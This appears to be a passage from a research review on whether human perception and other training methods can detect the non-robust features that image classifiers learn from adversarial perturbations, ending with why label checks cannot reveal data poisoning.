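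Nobody seems to have run these tests on the relabelled sets. Ilyas and colleagues made those sets by attacking a single network, and Elsayed and colleagues noticed in one example that perturbations looked less like the target class when they were made with fewer networks. In a variant of the side-by-side experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues made perturbations with convolutional networks and self-attention networks separately. People's choices matched the perturbations on 51.5% of trials for convolutional networks and 52.5% for self-attention networks. Because these two kinds of network process images very differently, Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle statistics of natural images.

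In other experiments, people guessed how a machine would label adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found reliable agreement with the machine for many kinds of image, including patterns like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found only weak agreement, which fell almost to chance after controls for the choice of images and answer options. Participants seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Many of these images were visibly strange, so both results are weak evidence about faint perturbations.

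### Do amplified perturbations look like anything?

A single network's perturbation usually looks like noise when amplified, but an average over many networks can show a recognisable object. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, used 270 networks to generate perturbations for 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes. For each photograph, they attacked ten slightly noisy copies with every network and averaged the 2,700 resulting perturbations. People shown only this amplified average named the photograph's class 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

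Menn and colleagues tested a separate network, but not people, on single-network perturbations. It identified the class from only 5.5% of these, compared with 56.0% of the averaged perturbations. The averaged perturbations also reduced the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%, while single-network perturbations of the same size reduced it to 63.3%. The recognisable content therefore seems to help the perturbations fool networks.

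However, these attacks were untargeted, and people recognised the original object in the perturbations, not the class that networks mistook it for. The perturbation that hid a shark resembled a faint negative of the shark, which reduced the contrast of its main features. With targeted attacks, recognisable changes appeared mainly between similar classes. For example, a hen perturbed towards "cock" gained a larger and redder crest. Between very different classes, such as a car and a snake, the changes differed from network to network, so averaging cancelled them out.

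Menn and colleagues suggest that their finding partly explains the 2019 result, since perturbations towards a new label might contain features of that class that people can recognise. But the relabelled sets came from targeted attacks on one network, often between unrelated classes such as "dog" and "ship". Menn and colleagues found the least recognisable content under those conditions.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested people with much larger perturbations. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet. The perturbations had an ℓ2 norm of up to 30, ten times the limit Ilyas and colleagues used on that dataset. A perturbation of norm 30, spread evenly over the image, changes each colour value by about 20 levels.

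When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. When the attack aimed at a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from a standard network hardly affected people's answers and did not shift them towards the target class. This weak effect is consistent with the small bias that Veerabadran and colleagues measured, because naming a picture is a much less sensitive test than comparing two versions of it.

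People can make sense of some adversarial perturbations, especially those that many networks share or that come from a robust network. They can make very little sense of perturbations from a single standard network, like those in the relabelled sets.

### High-frequency detail

Ordinary photographs also contain useful information that people can barely see. The low spatial frequencies in an image form broad patches of light and colour, and the high frequencies form fine detail. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs with all but the highest frequencies removed. What remained was almost invisible, but the networks reached about 50% accuracy, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

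This result supports the 2019 claim in a different way, because no crafting model was involved and the useful patterns can only have come from the photographs. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed it as another case of networks learning from data that seem meaningless to people. The patterns are better described as faint, though, since Yin and colleagues could make them visible by rescaling the pixel values.

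Standard networks seem to depend heavily on fine detail, though a network that can use it need not do so when broader shapes are available. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023), a standard CIFAR-10 network scored 18.6% on images that kept only the lowest frequencies. A network trained to rely on low frequencies scored 78.3% on the same images.

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues compared 14 people with 76 networks. They added noise to one narrow band of frequencies at a time and measured how much noise reduced accuracy to 50%. If a little noise in a band greatly reduces accuracy, the observer must be relying on that band. People relied on a band about one octave wide, meaning its highest frequency is twice its lowest. The networks' band was two to four times as wide and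 included both finer and coarser detail than people use.

Adversarial training widened the networks' band further, although Yin and colleagues found that it makes networks less sensitive to high frequencies. Both findings could be true if the band mostly expands towards low frequencies. Either way, a network can become more robust without using the same frequencies in an image as people.

### Universal perturbations

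A perturbation that looks more meaningful to people can be less useful to a network. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) studied universal perturbations, which push many different images towards the same target class, whereas an ordinary perturbation is made for one image.

When magnified, the universal perturbations contained shapes such as birds, dog and cat heads, and the outlines of cars. The parts that looked most like the target class were the best at fooling the network. The perturbations still worked to some extent when Park and colleagues shifted them across the image, whereas ordinary ones did no better than chance when shifted more than eight pixels.

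Park and colleagues then repeated the random-target experiment with both ordinary and universal perturbations, using ten groups of ImageNet classes and an ℓ2 budget of 6. Accuracy on clean images was 74.5% after training on ordinary perturbations and 23.2% after training on universal ones. Guessing would score 10%. Accuracy generally declined as each perturbation had to work on more images. It was 57.4% with eight images per perturbation, 34.3% with 16 and 19.1% with 256.

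A network learned more about birds from perturbations that look like noise than from universal perturbations with recognisable bird shapes. How a perturbation looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to how much a network can learn from it. The universal perturbations also transferred less well to other networks, which suggests that they contain fewer of the features that networks share.

However, the gap may exaggerate the difference in content. A universal perturbation can recur across many training images, so a network might learn to recognise the repeated pattern, as networks did with the random class patterns that Tao and colleagues used as poisons. It might then learn fewer of the features that also occur in clean photographs. Random targets also allow some leakage from robust features, so both scores may be slightly too high as measures of non-robust features.

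### What are the features useful for?

So far, "useful" has meant useful for predicting labels after ordinary training with labels. Li and colleagues argue that truly useful features should also help networks that learn in other ways. They tested three methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to respond similarly to altered copies of the same image. Masked image modelling hides parts of an image and trains the network to fill them in. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images.

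Li and colleagues rebuilt the "robustified" CIFAR-10 set and its counterpart, made with a standard network, that is meant to contain only non-robust features. They did not use the relabelled sets. They trained a network on each set with each method, then trained a linear classifier on the features the network had learned. They divided the classifier's test accuracy by the accuracy that the same method gave with the original images.

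Across the methods, the lowest fraction of the normal accuracy was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features. With contrastive learning, the fractions were 0.791 and 0.433, respectively.

They also extracted non-robust features from networks trained without labels and tested those features with all four methods. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10%:

| Source of the features | Training with labels | Contrastive learning | Masked image modelling | Diffusion model |
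|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive learning | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked image modelling | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion model | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

In every row, the features worked best with the method they came from, though only by a small margin for masked image modelling. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", patterns that help with one way of training and little else. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that an attacker adds to images and that a network can learn to use to classify them.

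Unlike an attacker's backdoor pattern, which is absent from ordinary photographs, the features that networks learned from the shifted-target set must be present in those photographs, since the networks could classify them.

The ratios may also be low because methods that fill in missing parts of an image or remove noise overlook non-robust features, even if those features are useful. When Li and colleagues made the robust images, they let the pixels change without limit, so the visible content could come to match the label. They restricted the non-robust images to an ℓ2 change of 0.5, which left the visible content of a randomly chosen picture almost intact. Training a network to fill in missing parts or remove noise strongly encourages it to learn that visible content, but does little to encourage it to learn a faint pattern on top. Training with labels encourages it to learn the pattern.

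Li and colleagues' attack results suggest that the methods also differ less sharply than the word "shortcut" implies. A standard attack reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 0.8%. Under an attack based on the full contrastive objective, accuracy was 70.3%, compared with 78.5% without an attack, but a simplified version reduced it to 33.2%.

The 2019 claim still holds in its original form, because non-robust features help ordinary classifiers predict the labels of new images. The results are evidence against the broader reading that these features are general properties of cats or ships that any good method of learning about images would discover.

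### Can an explanation be both faithful and understandable?

Many methods for explaining a network's decisions highlight the parts of an image that influenced its classification, and some favour smooth or natural-looking results so that people can interpret them. Ilyas and colleagues also concluded that if the network relies partly on non-robust features, these results may hide patterns that affected its answer.

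The published claim is that researchers cannot pursue explanations that are both faithful to a network and meaningful to people "independently from the training of the models themselves". They may therefore have to change the network as well as the explanation method. This is weaker than claiming that no explanation of a standard network can be both faithful and meaningful.

Adversarial training brings networks somewhat closer to human perception, as the experiments of Gaziv and colleagues show, but *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) found that differences remain. People could readily interpret the images that most strongly activated a robust network's outputs. However, the different-looking images that the network treated as equivalent were peculiar to it, and were not fully equivalent for people or other networks. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision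 variable correlation* also cites evidence that robust networks make different errors from people. An explanation that shows only the images that most strongly activate a network could therefore give the false impression that the network sees much as people do.

The stronger claim also assumes that people can understand a feature only if they can recognise it by eye. Yin and colleagues filtered images, measured the networks' accuracy on them, and found that networks can use very fine detail. This finding describes those networks faithfully and people can understand it, although nobody could have reached it by looking at the photographs.

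In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner asks whether human perception is the right standard. Buckner starts from a puzzle by Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations alone do not explain why we expect the next one to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution has shaped us to notice properties that helped our ancestors. This gives us some reason to trust the similarities we notice, but properties we fail to notice may still be useful for prediction.

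On this view, researchers should not dismiss a feature just because it is strange to people, and some sciences might advance by using such features. Buckner suggests that protein folding may be one of them. But a feature that predicts well may still be an artefact of the instrument. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, reliably indicates a bright light, although the scene has no streak of light where the flare appears. Buckner therefore argues that researchers need a theory of the artefacts that deep learning produces.

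The 2019 experiment cannot rule out artefacts of this kind. It shows that the patterns predict the class in new photographs, but the networks that supplied the patterns and those that learned from them process images in similar ways. A by-product of that shared processing could also predict the class. Li and colleagues found that the features worked much less well with other training methods, which makes this more plausible.

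Even so, researchers could come to understand a network's artefacts by learning what causes them, just as photographers understand lens flare because they know how it arises. Buckner's argument therefore allows for explanations that refer to these artefacts and are both faithful and understandable, but they may depend on a theory that does not yet exist.

### What checking the labels cannot reveal

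A person who checks images against their labels can confirm that the visible content matches, but cannot be sure what a model will learn from them. Fowl and colleagues' untargeted poison is the clearest example. Its images ruined a classifier when their labels looked right but trained a fairly accurate one when many labels looked wrong, so a person checking the labels would have chosen the harmful version over the useful one.

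The slight human sensitivity to perturbations would not help much in checking a dataset for poisoned images. At a rate of 52%, it takes about 2,400 independent choices to distinguish a real effect from guessing at the usual 5% significance level. The participants could also compare two versions of each picture and knew which class to look for, whereas someone checking a dataset normally has one version and doesn't know which class an attacker might have chosen.

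Amplification doesn't solve the problem either, because the checker would have to subtract the original photograph to isolate the perturbation, and anyone who had the originals could train on those instead. Filtering out everything except fine detail would make some perturbations easier to see, but ordinary photographs also contain fine detail, much of it useful.

The same limit applies to data that nobody has tampered with. The photographs in Yin and colleagues' experiment had correct labels, yet the networks could classify many of them by detail that a person checking the labels would never have considered. Label checks still catch ordinary mistakes, but finding out what a model learns from the images requires training a model on them and testing it on photographs from a separate, trusted source.
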